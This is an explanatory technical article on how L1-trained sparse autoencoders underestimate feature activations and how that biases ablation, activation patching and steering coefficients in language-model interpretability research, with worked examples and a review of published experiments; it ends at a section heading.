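# How underestimated sparse autoencoder activations affect steering, ablation and circuit attribution

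## What a sparse autoencoder reports and why the numbers come out low

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and updates that vector at each layer. Single entries rarely mean anything on their own. SAEs rest on the assumption that the meaningful units, or features, are directions in this vector space, that there are many more of them than the vector has entries, and that only a few are present at any one token. An SAE learns a dictionary of these directions and, for each token, outputs a short list of which ones are present and how strongly.

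The strengths in that list come out too low if the training penalized their size, as the prevailing method did in early 2024. This is usually called shrinkage, and sometimes feature suppression. It matters little for checking which directions are present, but people also use the strengths themselves. They set a strength to zero to see how the model's output changes, add a multiple of a direction to steer the model's behaviour, or multiply strengths by gradients to estimate how much each direction contributed to an answer. Shrinkage affects each of these uses by a different amount, and can make some results too low and others too high.

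### The equations

Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer of the model reads from and adds its own result to. Others work on the output of a single component. Call the vector x and let it have d entries. The standard design, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, has an encoder and a decoder:

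f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU). What remains is one number for each latent, the name for a single unit of the dictionary. Latent i has the reported activation f_i, which is zero for most latents at most tokens, and a decoder direction v_i, which is a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. It never matches x exactly, and the difference is the error term, e = x − x̂. By definition, then,

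x = b_dec + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + e.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation and so keeps most latents at zero. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step against the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes per small change in that weight.

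A network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent this, trainers commonly fix the length of each v_i at one. An activation of f_i = 3 then means three units of length along v_i, so f can be compared with the true strength g, the amount of the feature's direction present in x. Nobody knows g exactly except in toy models, where the experimenter put the features in.

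Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the encoder f both determines which latents are active and estimates how strong they are. The sparsity penalty is there to keep few latents active, but it also biases the strength estimates downward.

### One feature under an L1 penalty

Wright and Sharkey (2024), whom Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit with drawing attention to shrinkage, worked out the simplest case. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of entries, ‖x̂ − x‖²/d + c|f|. Suppose that a single feature is present with strength g and that the decoder has learned its direction perfectly. If the SAE reports f, the reconstruction misses by g − f, and the loss is

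(g − f)²/d + cf.

Raising f by a small step lowers the first term at the rate 2(g − f)/d and raises the second at the rate c. The gain shrinks as f approaches g, while the cost per step stays the same. The two balance before f gets there, at 2(g − f)/d = c, which gives

f = g − cd/2.

The shortfall δ = g − f is cd/2, whatever the strength of the feature. It doesn't depend on the feature's frequency either, because a token without the feature adds nothing to the loss when f is zero. If g is below cd/2, raising f above zero increases the loss, so the best value of f is zero and the feature is not listed as active.

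With Wright and Sharkey's experimental settings, c = 0.002 and d = 512, the shortfall is about 0.51. A feature of strength 5 therefore gets an activation of 4.49, a loss of about a tenth. A feature of strength 1 loses about half its strength, and a feature of strength 0.5 gets an activation of zero.

Penalty coefficients from different papers can't be compared without checking how each paper defines its loss. In the version without the division by d, the shortfall is λ/2. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) puts a factor of one half in front of the squared error, so the shortfall is λ.

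The Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty, has the same bias. The bias comes from the objective, so a better encoder would not remove it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) finds the activations by iterative optimisation, without an encoder, and still has this bias, because the L1 objective favours smaller coefficients even when the right latents are already selected.

Real features overlap, which changes the shortfall somewhat. If two active latents have directions with cosine similarity ρ, solving the same problem for both gives each a shortfall of δ/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5, each falls short by two thirds of δ, because extra activation on one partly makes up for the shortfall in the other. If the directions point partly against each other, each latent falls short by more than δ. The description "a constant amount less" is therefore exact for orthogonal features and an approximation otherwise.

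It also depends on the encoder being able to subtract. For a feature that varies in strength from token to token, the encoder can produce g − δ every time only by means of its bias, which it sets to −δ. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) had already noted that a rectified-linear unit with a bias acts as a one-sided shrink function, which is this same operation. Take the bias away, so that the encoder can only multiply g by some factor s, and minimising the average loss gives

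s = 1 − δ · E[g]/E[g²],

where E is the average over the tokens on which the feature is present. Now every activation of the latent loses the same fraction. Suppose the feature is present at strength 2 and strength 10 equally often and δ is 1. Subtraction reports 1 and 9, while rescaling reports about 1.8 and 8.8. Rescaling keeps the ratio between weak and strong occurrences correct within the latent, and even the weakest occurrence stays above zero. Subtraction turns a ratio of 1 to 5 into 1 to 9, and it would wipe out any occurrence weaker than δ. A trained encoder probably sits somewhere between the two, since its one bias per latent also has to keep out interference from other features.

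When Wright and Sharkey let the scale of each latent in trained SAEs readjust without the penalty, weakly activating latents needed larger multipliers, as the formula's constant subtraction predicts. But latents that were active more often also needed larger multipliers, and the formula does not include frequency. They reported this as a disagreement with their own theory, and the one-feature case does not explain it.

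### What the length of a reconstruction can and cannot show

Since g can't be measured in a real model, the first evidence came from comparing vector lengths. If activations are too small, the reconstruction should be shorter than the original. Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and averaged the ratio ‖x̂‖/‖x‖. It was 0.89, 0.87, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.87 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last. These are 2024 results from small dictionaries on a very small model, and there is no settled explanation for the last layer's higher ratio. Perhaps its features are much stronger, so the same subtraction removes a smaller fraction of their activation, but the ratios alone cannot confirm that.

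It is tempting to read 0.87 as "13% shrinkage". That is too quick, because an imperfect reconstruction ought to be shorter than its target even with no penalty at all. Suppose x̂ points 20 degrees away from x. The length that brings it closest to x is then the length of x times the cosine of 20 degrees, or 0.94; anything longer adds more error sideways than it removes along x. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the average version. For a reconstruction with no bias in its length,

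E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖².

An SAE that leaves a tenth of the squared length unexplained should therefore have a root-mean-square length ratio of √0.9, about 0.95.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" separates shrinkage from the length lost to imperfect directions by defining a relative reconstruction bias γ, the number by which every reconstruction should be divided to minimise the squared error. It equals E‖x̂‖²/E[x̂·x], where x is the original activation and x̂ its reconstruction, and it is one when the lengths are as good as the directions allow. On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, SAEs with an L1 penalty had γ below one, so some of the missing length is due to shrinkage. On the one-layer model, the paper reports that γ fell further as the penalty coefficient λ rose. The paper's alternative, the gated SAE, applies the penalty only to the part of the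 encoder that decides whether a latent is active, and its γ was about one.

It is harder to say how much, as a more recent measurement shows. Chaudhry and colleagues trained several kinds of dictionary on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and found that the plain L1 version lost up to about 25% of magnitude when about 22 latents were active per token. They also measured a ratio of lengths, though they added up absolute values instead of squares, so the 25% includes whatever the geometry accounts for. A TopK dictionary, which has no size penalty, had a ratio of 0.954 on the same layer when it was allowed 128 active latents per token, and it explained 90.4% of the variance. The square root of 0.904 is 0.951. The two figures are slightly different kinds of quantity, but geometry alone seems to account for the missing 5%.

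The same reasoning applies to the L1 dictionary's 25% loss of length. With 16 and 32 active latents, their TopK dictionaries explained 68% and 76% of the variance, so an unbiased reconstruction would have a length ratio of roughly 0.82 to 0.87. On that estimate, half or more of the L1 dictionary's loss would have occurred without any shrinkage. The estimate is rough because explained variance leaves out the average activation vector, and a large average pulls the ratio towards one. In their synthetic test with a strong component common to all features, TopK explained only 47% of the variance and still had a ratio of 0.996. A low length ratio is best treated as a sign of a problem, and γ better measures how much of that problem comes from the penalty.

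### Which dictionaries are affected

The same derivation applies to any penalty that is a smooth function of the activation. The shortfall is proportional to the slope of the penalty at the reported value. An L1 penalty has the same slope everywhere, so strong and weak latents lose the same amount. A penalty that levels off, such as one based on tanh, has almost no slope at large activations, so it barely reduces strong latents but still reduces weak ones.

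TopK dictionaries keep the k largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. They have no penalty on activation size, and their errors show no consistent direction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced TopK to this field, reports that refitting the magnitudes of the active latents tended to raise them in L1-trained models but not in TopK ones. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model and found an average rise of 22.5% for L1 and a change of −0.05% for TopK. Individual TopK activations can still be wrong, and refitting improved TopK reconstructions too.

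The derivation applies if the training loss penalizes the size of the activations, whatever the architecture is called. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, adds an L1 term to the TopK loss, so the derivation also applies to a dictionary trained that way.

### Four features and the missing eleven

In a made-up example, four features, A, B, C and D, are present at one token. Their directions are orthogonal, the dictionary has learned all four perfectly, and the shortfall is 1. Suppose also that an output, such as the model's score for a particular next word, depends linearly on the activation vector. Each feature then has an output weight, which is the amount the output rises per unit of the feature. A feature's contribution is its strength times its weight.

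| Feature | True strength | Reported activation | Output weight | True contribution | Reported contribution | Left in the error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 29 | 18 | 11 |

The length ratio for this token is about 0.87, close to what Wright and Sharkey measured in the middle layers of Pythia-70M. The ratio doesn't show that B has lost a third of its strength, C two thirds and D all of it. Length depends on the squares of the activations, so the ratio mostly reflects A, the largest activation, which lost only a tenth.

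The features contribute 29 to the score, and the latents account for 18 of it. The other 11 is still in the model, in the error term e. Since x is exactly the reconstruction plus e, whatever shrinkage removes from the reported activations goes into e. Here e consists of one unit each of A, B and C and the whole 0.8 of D, which together contribute 11 after multiplying by the output weights. Seven of that 11 comes from A, B and C, whose latents are active but too low. The other four comes from D, and nothing in the list of active latents indicates that D is present.

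Shrinkage makes part of an L1 dictionary's error term, e, systematic. At the exact optimum of the L1 problem, e has the same component, δ, along the direction of every active latent. This follows from the optimality condition in Chaudhry et al. with their additional terms set to zero, and it holds for both overlapping and orthogonal features. A single-pass encoder only approximates the optimum, so in practice the components will scatter around δ. A real SAE's error term also contains features that have no latent in the dictionary, and parts of x missed because a decoder direction is slightly wrong, so you can't tell from its size alone how much of it is shrinkage.

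## What zeroing a latent removes and what it leaves

Researchers often test whether a model uses a feature by ablating it. They set the latent's activation to zero, decode, and run the later layers on the result. Zeroing removes f units of the feature's direction, but the model's activation contained g units. What happens to the remaining δ units depends on how the experimenter handles the error term.

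### Keeping or dropping the error term

One option is to keep it. The experimenters in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) encode the activation, zero the chosen latents, decode, and add the original error back before the model continues. Everything cancels except the part that belongs to the zeroed latents. With a single latent i, the next layer receives

x − f_i v_i.

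*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts this product from the residual stream directly, which has the same effect. Either way, the feature's strength goes from g to g − f, which is δ. This remainder survives because it was in the error term, which the experimenter added back.

The other option is to drop the error term and run the later layers on the reconstruction alone. Zeroing the latent then brings the feature to zero, but the feature was only at strength f before the edit because the reconstruction underestimates it. This edit moves the feature from f to 0, while the edit that keeps the error term moves it from g to δ. Both reduce the feature by f, so if the output depends linearly on the activation, the measured effect in both cases is f times the output weight, while the true effect is g times the weight.

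Here is what that does to features A to D from the earlier example, with a shortfall of 1:

| Feature | True strength | Strength removed | Share removed | True effect on the score | Measured effect | Drop from the original model, error term dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 67% | 12 | 8 | 19 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

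The measured ablation effects equal the reported contributions from the earlier example. A has the larger effect, even though B contributes more to the score.

The last column shows a mistake that is possible only when the error term is gone. The original model scores 29 and the reconstruction scores 18. Ablating A in the reconstruction lowers the score to 9. Anyone who compares that with the original 29 will attribute a drop of 20 to A, although 11 of those points come from removing the error term. The same comparison makes D appear to have an effect of 11, even though its latent was already at zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this mistake by reporting drops relative to the reconstruction.

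Real outputs are not linear, so the two protocols can disagree. Suppose the score rises with B up to strength 1 and is flat above that. Removing B completely would then eliminate its whole effect on the score. If the error term is kept, zeroing the latent lowers B from 3 to 1 and the score doesn't change. If the error term is dropped, zeroing lowers B from 2 to 0 and the whole effect disappears. If the score instead responds to B only above strength 2, the effect shows up only when the error term is kept. Running both protocols takes little compute, but a disagreement doesn't prove shrinkage, since dropping the error term changes much else in the activation.

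*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because "it has no strength to tune". The experimenter doesn't choose a number when making the edit, but in an L1 dictionary, the earlier choice of penalty coefficient λ affects how much of each feature zeroing removes. Zeroing the same feature in two dictionaries with different values of λ can therefore remove different amounts of it.

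The table assumes that δ is the same for every latent. Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* partly supports this. After readjustment without the penalty, the increase in a latent's average activation in layer 5 had almost no correlation with the logarithm of activation strength (−0.078), but correlated clearly with the logarithm of frequency (0.569). With frequency held fixed, the correlation with strength rose to 0.378. So zeroing probably leaves more behind for latents that fire often.

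They also describe a cause of low activations unrelated to the penalty. Other features add noise to the encoder's input, and noise in a regression's input lowers the coefficient it learns. This effect, called regression dilution, could in principle also leave a remainder in dictionaries without an L1 penalty. When Bal refitted TopK activations, the average change was near zero, which suggests that the effect was small in that toy model.

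### Means and values from other prompts

Some experimenters use mean-ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of text instead of with zero, so that the edited activation stays closer to what the model usually produces. This also changes how much the shortfall matters, because the average is too low as well.

Suppose the latent fires on a fraction p of the reference tokens and the feature is absent from the rest. The average reported activation is then below the true average by pδ. At a token where the latent fires, the reported activation is low by δ, so the change from one to the other is too small by

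(1 − p)δ.

If the latent fires on every reference token, p is 1 and the error cancels completely. That could happen with a reference set of near-identical prompts, but it won't over general text. In Wright and Sharkey's dictionaries, an average of 13 to 81 of the 2,048 latents fired per token, depending on the layer. The average latent therefore fired on less than 4% of tokens, so mean-ablation over such text would keep at least 96% of the shortfall and, for most latents, would hardly differ from zeroing.

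Patching between prompts is similar. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in some detail, then gives a latent in one run the activation it had in the other. If B has strength 3 in the first prompt and 2 in the second, the latent's activations are 2 and 1. Both pairs differ by 1, so the shortfall cancels. If B is absent from the second prompt, the activations are 2 and 0, so the patch changes B by 2 instead of 3. If the output is linear in B, removing B has three times the effect of weakening it by one unit, but comparing the two patches would suggest it has only twice the effect.

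A feature that stays below δ in both prompts is left out of the attribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps the error term in its experiments, and only latents whose activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts can get a nonzero score. Its dictionaries have no L1 penalty. With an L1 dictionary, feature D could fall from 0.8 to 0 between the two prompts and its latent would still score zero.

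The cancellation also requires the encoder to subtract the same amount each time. If the encoder instead scales activations to 88% of their true strength, every difference between prompts also shrinks to 88% of its true size, including differences between two prompts on which the latent fires.

### Projecting out the direction

There is a way to remove a feature without using its activation at all. Take the component of x along the decoder direction, x·v, and subtract it:

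x − (x·v)v.

In the example with orthogonal features, this removes all of A, B and C. It also removes D, but because D's latent is inactive, someone has to know which direction to remove. Shrinkage doesn't affect the amount removed.

But the projection removes everything that lies along v, whichever feature put it there. Suppose A and B are the only features present, with strengths 10 and 3, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The component of x along B's direction is then 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6, so projection removes twice as much as B contributed. Zeroing B's latent removes about 2.2. B's true contribution, 3, lies between these two amounts here, but that isn't guaranteed. With a cosine similarity of −0.3, the contributions of A and B along B's direction cancel, and projection removes nothing. The constant part of the activation, b_dec, can also have a component along v, so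 the amount removed depends on whether the experimenter subtracts b_dec first.

Zeroing a latent leaves behind the part of the feature's activation that the autoencoder failed to capture, and projecting out the latent's direction also removes other features that share it. If projection has a much larger effect than zeroing, either could explain the difference.

### Other reasons for a small effect

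Zeroing latents is often enough to lower task accuracy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, zeroing selected groups of latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type, including those with the ReLU dictionary. In one case, zeroing nine latents of a TopK dictionary reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing random groups of nine latents with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

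Shrinkage is one possible explanation when zeroing a latent has little effect. Unlike the others, it predicts that setting the activation to −δ instead of zero would finish removing the feature, because zeroing leaves δ units of it when the error term is kept.

The simplest of them is that several latents represent the same concept, so the rest are still active after one is zeroed. In the aircraft study, suppressing a single latent in an image classifier reduced the evidence for the right class only slightly, which the paper attributes to evidence spread over several latents and image locations. Ablating the whole group would test this explanation. In an L1 dictionary, however, splitting a concept across latents also increases the amount left after all of them are zeroed, because each activation is underestimated by δ. Suppose δ is 1 and a concept contributes 6 to an output through one latent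 of strength 6 with a weight of 1. Zeroing that latent leaves 1. If the same 6 comes from three orthogonal latents of strength 2, zeroing all three leaves 3.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) study how chat models represent the assistant and its role-play personas. They chose steering over ablation partly because zeroing one latent can leave others that produce the same behaviour. They add that the model can get the same information from several tokens, so a behaviour removed at one position can come back from another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it, though they give no figures. They used JumpReLU dictionaries, which set an activation to zero below a learned threshold and otherwise leave it unchanged. The usual penalty for these dictionaries counts active latents regardless of their size,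 so the L1 shortfall is an unlikely explanation for this result.

Later layers could also compensate for the edit. If a later component changes its output when the feature disappears, the final effect can be small even if the feature was removed completely. In that case a more accurate activation would not help. One could test for compensation by holding the later components at their original outputs while making the edit.

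Absorption can make the effect of zeroing a latent exactly zero. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a dictionary from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, in which one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A latent specific to that word fires instead, and its decoder direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction. The decoder direction's cosine similarity with the direction of a linear classifier for the letter is 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent's activation is about five times as large, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it, with the error term kept, affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When they first removed the classifier's direction from the latent,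 ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

Ablating the general latent on "short" has no effect, while ablating the specific latent removes both the word and its first letter. Absorption therefore makes the first effect too small and the second too large, whereas shrinkage makes both too small. Absorption can also occur without noticeable shrinkage. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a toy model whose features all had strength 1, using an L1 coefficient of 0.00003. With either of the usual forms of the loss, the shortfall there would be less than a thousandth. Partial absorption is harder to tell apart from shrinkage because the general latent still fires, but weakly.

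The last possibility is that the latent never fires for the feature. Bal tested this in a toy model that represents 22 features well. For each feature, he found the closest decoder direction, presented the feature alone, and zeroed the matching latent. He measured the effect relative to the reconstruction. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 ablations had exactly zero effect because the latent had not fired on any of 500 samples. In a good dictionary, 2 of the 22 had no effect. Both were TopK dictionaries, so an L1 penalty can't be the cause.

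The abstract says the 17 features (77%) had passed a standard recovery test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. That looks like an overstatement, since the body of the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above that mark. In a more controlled rerun, 18 features passed in the degraded dictionary, and 3 of those had latents that never fired. In the good dictionary, the count was again 2 of 22. Both came from pairs of features that the toy model stores in one direction with opposite signs. The dictionary learned one latent for each pair, and since activations can't be negative, that latent fires for one feature and never for the other.

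Bal also tested 83 hand-written concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only seven reached a much looser cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of those had a latent that never fired, which leaves too few to estimate a rate.

Shrinkage can also keep a latent from activating, as it does for D, but only when the feature is weak. If the latent stays inactive when the feature is strong, the problem has another cause.

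Bal's opposite-sign pairs also count against the idea that steering is a safer test than ablation. Adding the latent's direction with the right sign raised the missing feature in the output, even though the latent never fires for that feature. Steering shows that the direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the latent normally produces it. If Danilov and colleagues used steering to decide which behaviour to link to each latent, some of their failed ablations may have given the correct result.

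### Zero against negative values in Gemma

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They concluded that zeroing latents is ineffective and that the latents must be set to negative values. Shrinkage might explain this, because removing a leftover δ would require a negative value.

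The evidence they show against zeroing is a case study of one latent and one multiple-choice question. The latent, in layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, fires on text about evolution and natural selection, with a maximum activation of 10.88 on the biology questions. The question was about antibiotic resistance in bats. Wherever the latent fired, they replaced its activation with a fixed value:

- At 0, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99.
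- At −5, very little had changed.
- Between −10 and −15, the probability began to fall.
- At about −18 to −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99.

They trained this SAE themselves and do not specify the penalty. If it was L1 and they kept the error term, setting the latent to −5 would leave δ − 5 of the feature. With a δ of 5 or less, that setting would have removed the feature completely or overshot, but the answer stayed the same, so a shortfall of that size can't explain why zeroing failed. For the flip to mark the point where removal was complete, δ would have to be about 18. A latent that peaks at 10.88 would then represent a feature that reaches about 29, and the dictionary would miss every feature weaker than 18, which seems very unlikely. This argument has a gap because the edit applies only where the latent fires, so it leaves the feature unchanged at tokens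 where it is present but weaker than δ.

Zeroing may also have had a larger effect than the change in probability suggests. If the right answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) leads the nearest rival's by 8, its probability is about 0.9997. If an ablation removes more than a third of that lead, reducing it to 5, the probability is still about 0.993.

Large negative values are also useful in dictionaries trained without an L1 penalty, where they can't be correcting for an L1 shortfall. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested one such dictionary, from Gemma Scope for gemma-2-2b, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. One of their best settings fixed five biology-related latents at −300 whenever they were active, which lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.6% to 29.9% (guessing would give 25%). Another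 set a latent associated with refusal to −500 and lowered accuracy to 27.2%.

Farrell and colleagues considered whether such edits work by disruption. The encoder would detect biology, and a large added vector would then push the activation outside its normal range. To test this, they kept the original latents as triggers but replaced their decoder directions with those of randomly chosen latents. On gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage elsewhere, so the specific directions mattered. On gemma-2b-it, the model in the case study, random directions worked about as well as the original ones.

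## How large a steering coefficient must be

The dictionary determines the size of the edit when an experimenter zeroes a latent, but in steering the experimenter chooses the size, and often chooses a very large one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, steered Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with an L1 dictionary and found that interesting results typically required activations beyond the range the latent reached on ordinary text. Shrinkage inflates some steering coefficients because an L1 dictionary underestimates that range, but it inflates them by far less than the factors of five or ten that people use.

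### Adding, clamping and scaling

"Steering" covers several different edits, and shrinkage enters each of them differently.

The simplest way to steer is to add a fixed multiple of the decoder direction v, which turns x into x + αv and changes the feature's strength from g to g + α. This change doesn't depend on the latent's activation, so shrinkage can't distort it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds 1.0 times the direction in every model, with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries.

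Clamping replaces the latent's activation with a target value t. If the experimenter keeps the error term, the next layer receives

x + (t − f)v,

and the feature's strength becomes g − f + t, which is t + δ. Take feature B from the earlier example, with a true strength of 3 and a reported activation of 2. Clamping it at 10 brings it to 11. Where the feature is absent, the clamp lands on its target, and where the feature is present but weaker than δ, the overshoot is whatever was there. Without the error term, the clamp always lands on t, but then every other feature in the activation drops to its reported value.

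An overshoot of 1 hardly matters for a target of 10, but it can reverse the edit when the target is inside the normal range. Suppose someone clamps B at 2.5 to weaken it slightly. B's true strength is 3, but the latent's activation is only 2, so the clamp adds 0.5 and raises B to 3.5. Duan avoids clamping for a related reason that applies to any dictionary. A clamp lowers a latent when it is above the target and raises it when it is below, so the effect can change sign between contexts, and shrinkage moves the point where the sign changes.

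The experimenter can also multiply the current activation by a factor m. If they keep the error term, this adds (m − 1)f units of the direction, and the strength becomes mg − (m − 1)δ. Doubling feature B's activation therefore gives a strength of 5 instead of 6. Feature D has a true strength of 0.8, but it stays at 0.8 however large m is because its reported activation is zero.

### Five times the maximum

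A steering coefficient α of 50 adds 50 units of a direction, whichever dictionary the direction comes from. But a coefficient set as a multiple of observed activation, such as "five times the maximum", will be smaller than intended, because the sparse autoencoder underestimates the maximum.

Suppose that the strengths of A, B and C in the earlier example are the largest these features ever reach, and that δ is again 1. Someone who wants five times the true maximum gets this:

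| Feature | True maximum | Reported maximum | Five times true | Five times reported | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 50 | 45 | 5.6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15 |

If the dictionary misses a share s of a latent's true maximum activation, the multiplier has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to compensate. The factor is 1.11 for a 10% shortfall and 1.33 for a 25% shortfall. Because the shortfall varies between latents, the same multiplier also steers some of them more strongly than others. At "five times the maximum", latent A gets 90% of the intended steering strength and latent C gets only a third, so if A steers the model and C doesn't, some of the difference may come from how much each maximum was underestimated.

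Templeton and colleagues express their clamps this way, taking the maximum over the dictionary's training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, similarly add a steering factor times a scale such as the latent's maximum activation. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, noticed that models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. When they measured the effects of many directions, they therefore raised α for each one until the model's prediction loss was 0.5 above its normal level. Shrinkage does not affect a coefficient chosen by this method.

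### The Golden Gate coefficients

The best-known large coefficients come from Templeton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, in which they clamped one latent at every token in the model's middle layer and kept the error term. When they clamped a Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure latent to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They usually tried multiples between −10 and 10, and found that at around 100 times the maximum the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

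Suppose steering requires only the feature's true maximum activation. Shrinkage could then explain coefficients of 5 and 10 times the reported maximum only if the dictionary missed 80% and 90% of the feature at its strongest, respectively.

Their training settings allow a rough check. The loss doesn't divide the squared error by the number of entries, and the L1 coefficient λ was 5, so the one-feature calculation gives a shortfall of λ/2, or 2.5. They had rescaled the activations so that a typical entry of the vector has a size of about 1. For a shortfall of 2.5 to explain the tenfold clamp, the bridge latent's measured maximum would have to be 0.28, well below the size of a typical entry. For the fivefold clamp, the transit latent's would have to be about 0.6. Such low maximums seem very unlikely for latents whose strongest activations are such clear examples of the concept. A latent with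 a measured maximum of 22.5 would have lost 10% of its true value to the same shortfall, and one with a measured maximum of 7.5 would have lost 25%.

If reported activations are 10 to 25% below their true values, a clamp at 5 times the reported maximum is at 3.75 to 4.5 times the true maximum, and a clamp at 10 times is at 7.5 to 9 times. The fivefold clamp exceeds the reported maximum by four times that maximum, and shrinkage accounts for 0.11 to 0.33 of those four, or 3 to 8%. For the tenfold clamp, the share is 1 to 4%.

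Even these figures are probably too high for strong latents. The 10 to 25% range comes from average reconstruction lengths, which include losses unrelated to the penalty. A latent's maximum activation also loses a smaller share than its typical activation. Latents that are weak even at their maximum are the exception, as C shows.

### Coefficients without an L1 penalty

Steering with dictionaries trained without an L1 penalty, such as Gemma Scope or TopK dictionaries, should show whether shrinkage is the main reason for large coefficients. If it is, latents in these dictionaries should steer the model at about their ordinary activations.

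A clean version of this test would compare the multipliers that work best for L1 and TopK dictionaries trained on the same layer. Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries suitable for this comparison, on three models and in five architectures that included TopK and ReLU with an L1 penalty, and tried six steering factors for each concept. Their steering scores can't reveal shrinkage, because each concept is scored at its own best factor, which compensates for a low maximum activation. The chosen factors could reveal it, but the six would have to be quite close together for a 25% shortfall in that maximum to reliably change which one worked best.

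Most other coefficients for these dictionaries are absolute lengths, with no maximum to divide by. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamped Gemma Scope latents in a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters, at values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. For Gemma Scope latents the median was 3 in most conditions and 5 in a late layer of the larger model. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, it was 5. (BatchTopK is a form of TopK that applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens.)

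Both groups use multiples of Gemma Scope decoder directions, yet one reports a median coefficient of 3 and the other starts its search at 100. Getting ten more refusals per hundred prompts is easier than getting a topic into fluent text, but that may not fully explain a roughly thirtyfold difference. The two sets of coefficients may not be in the same units.

The spread of coefficients within one of Khan and colleagues' dictionaries is more informative, and it doesn't depend on units. They tested 100 latents from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model. To reach the threshold, 87 needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5 and one needed 10. The other 12 had not reached it at 20, the largest value tried. So even without L1 shrinkage, latents in the same dictionary with the same target behaviour can need coefficients that differ by a factor of ten or more. By comparison, correcting a 25% shortfall takes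 a factor of 1.33.

In an attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a layer-15 latent for the Eiffel Tower, the best coefficient was about twice the latent's maximum activation of 4.77. That is roughly half the length of a typical activation vector at that layer. Coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and five to ten times the maximum would have been 24 to 48. Shrinkage could not plausibly explain even a multiple of two, because the dictionary would have to underestimate the feature by half at its peak.

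Clamping also worked better than adding in that experiment, making the tower appear in more answers without reducing fluency. The overshoot of δ is unlikely to be the reason, since it occurs only at tokens where the feature is already present. Clamping may counteract other latents that suppress the tower, but nobody has confirmed this. Tests on Gemma models did not reproduce the advantage.

### Latents that detect a concept without producing it

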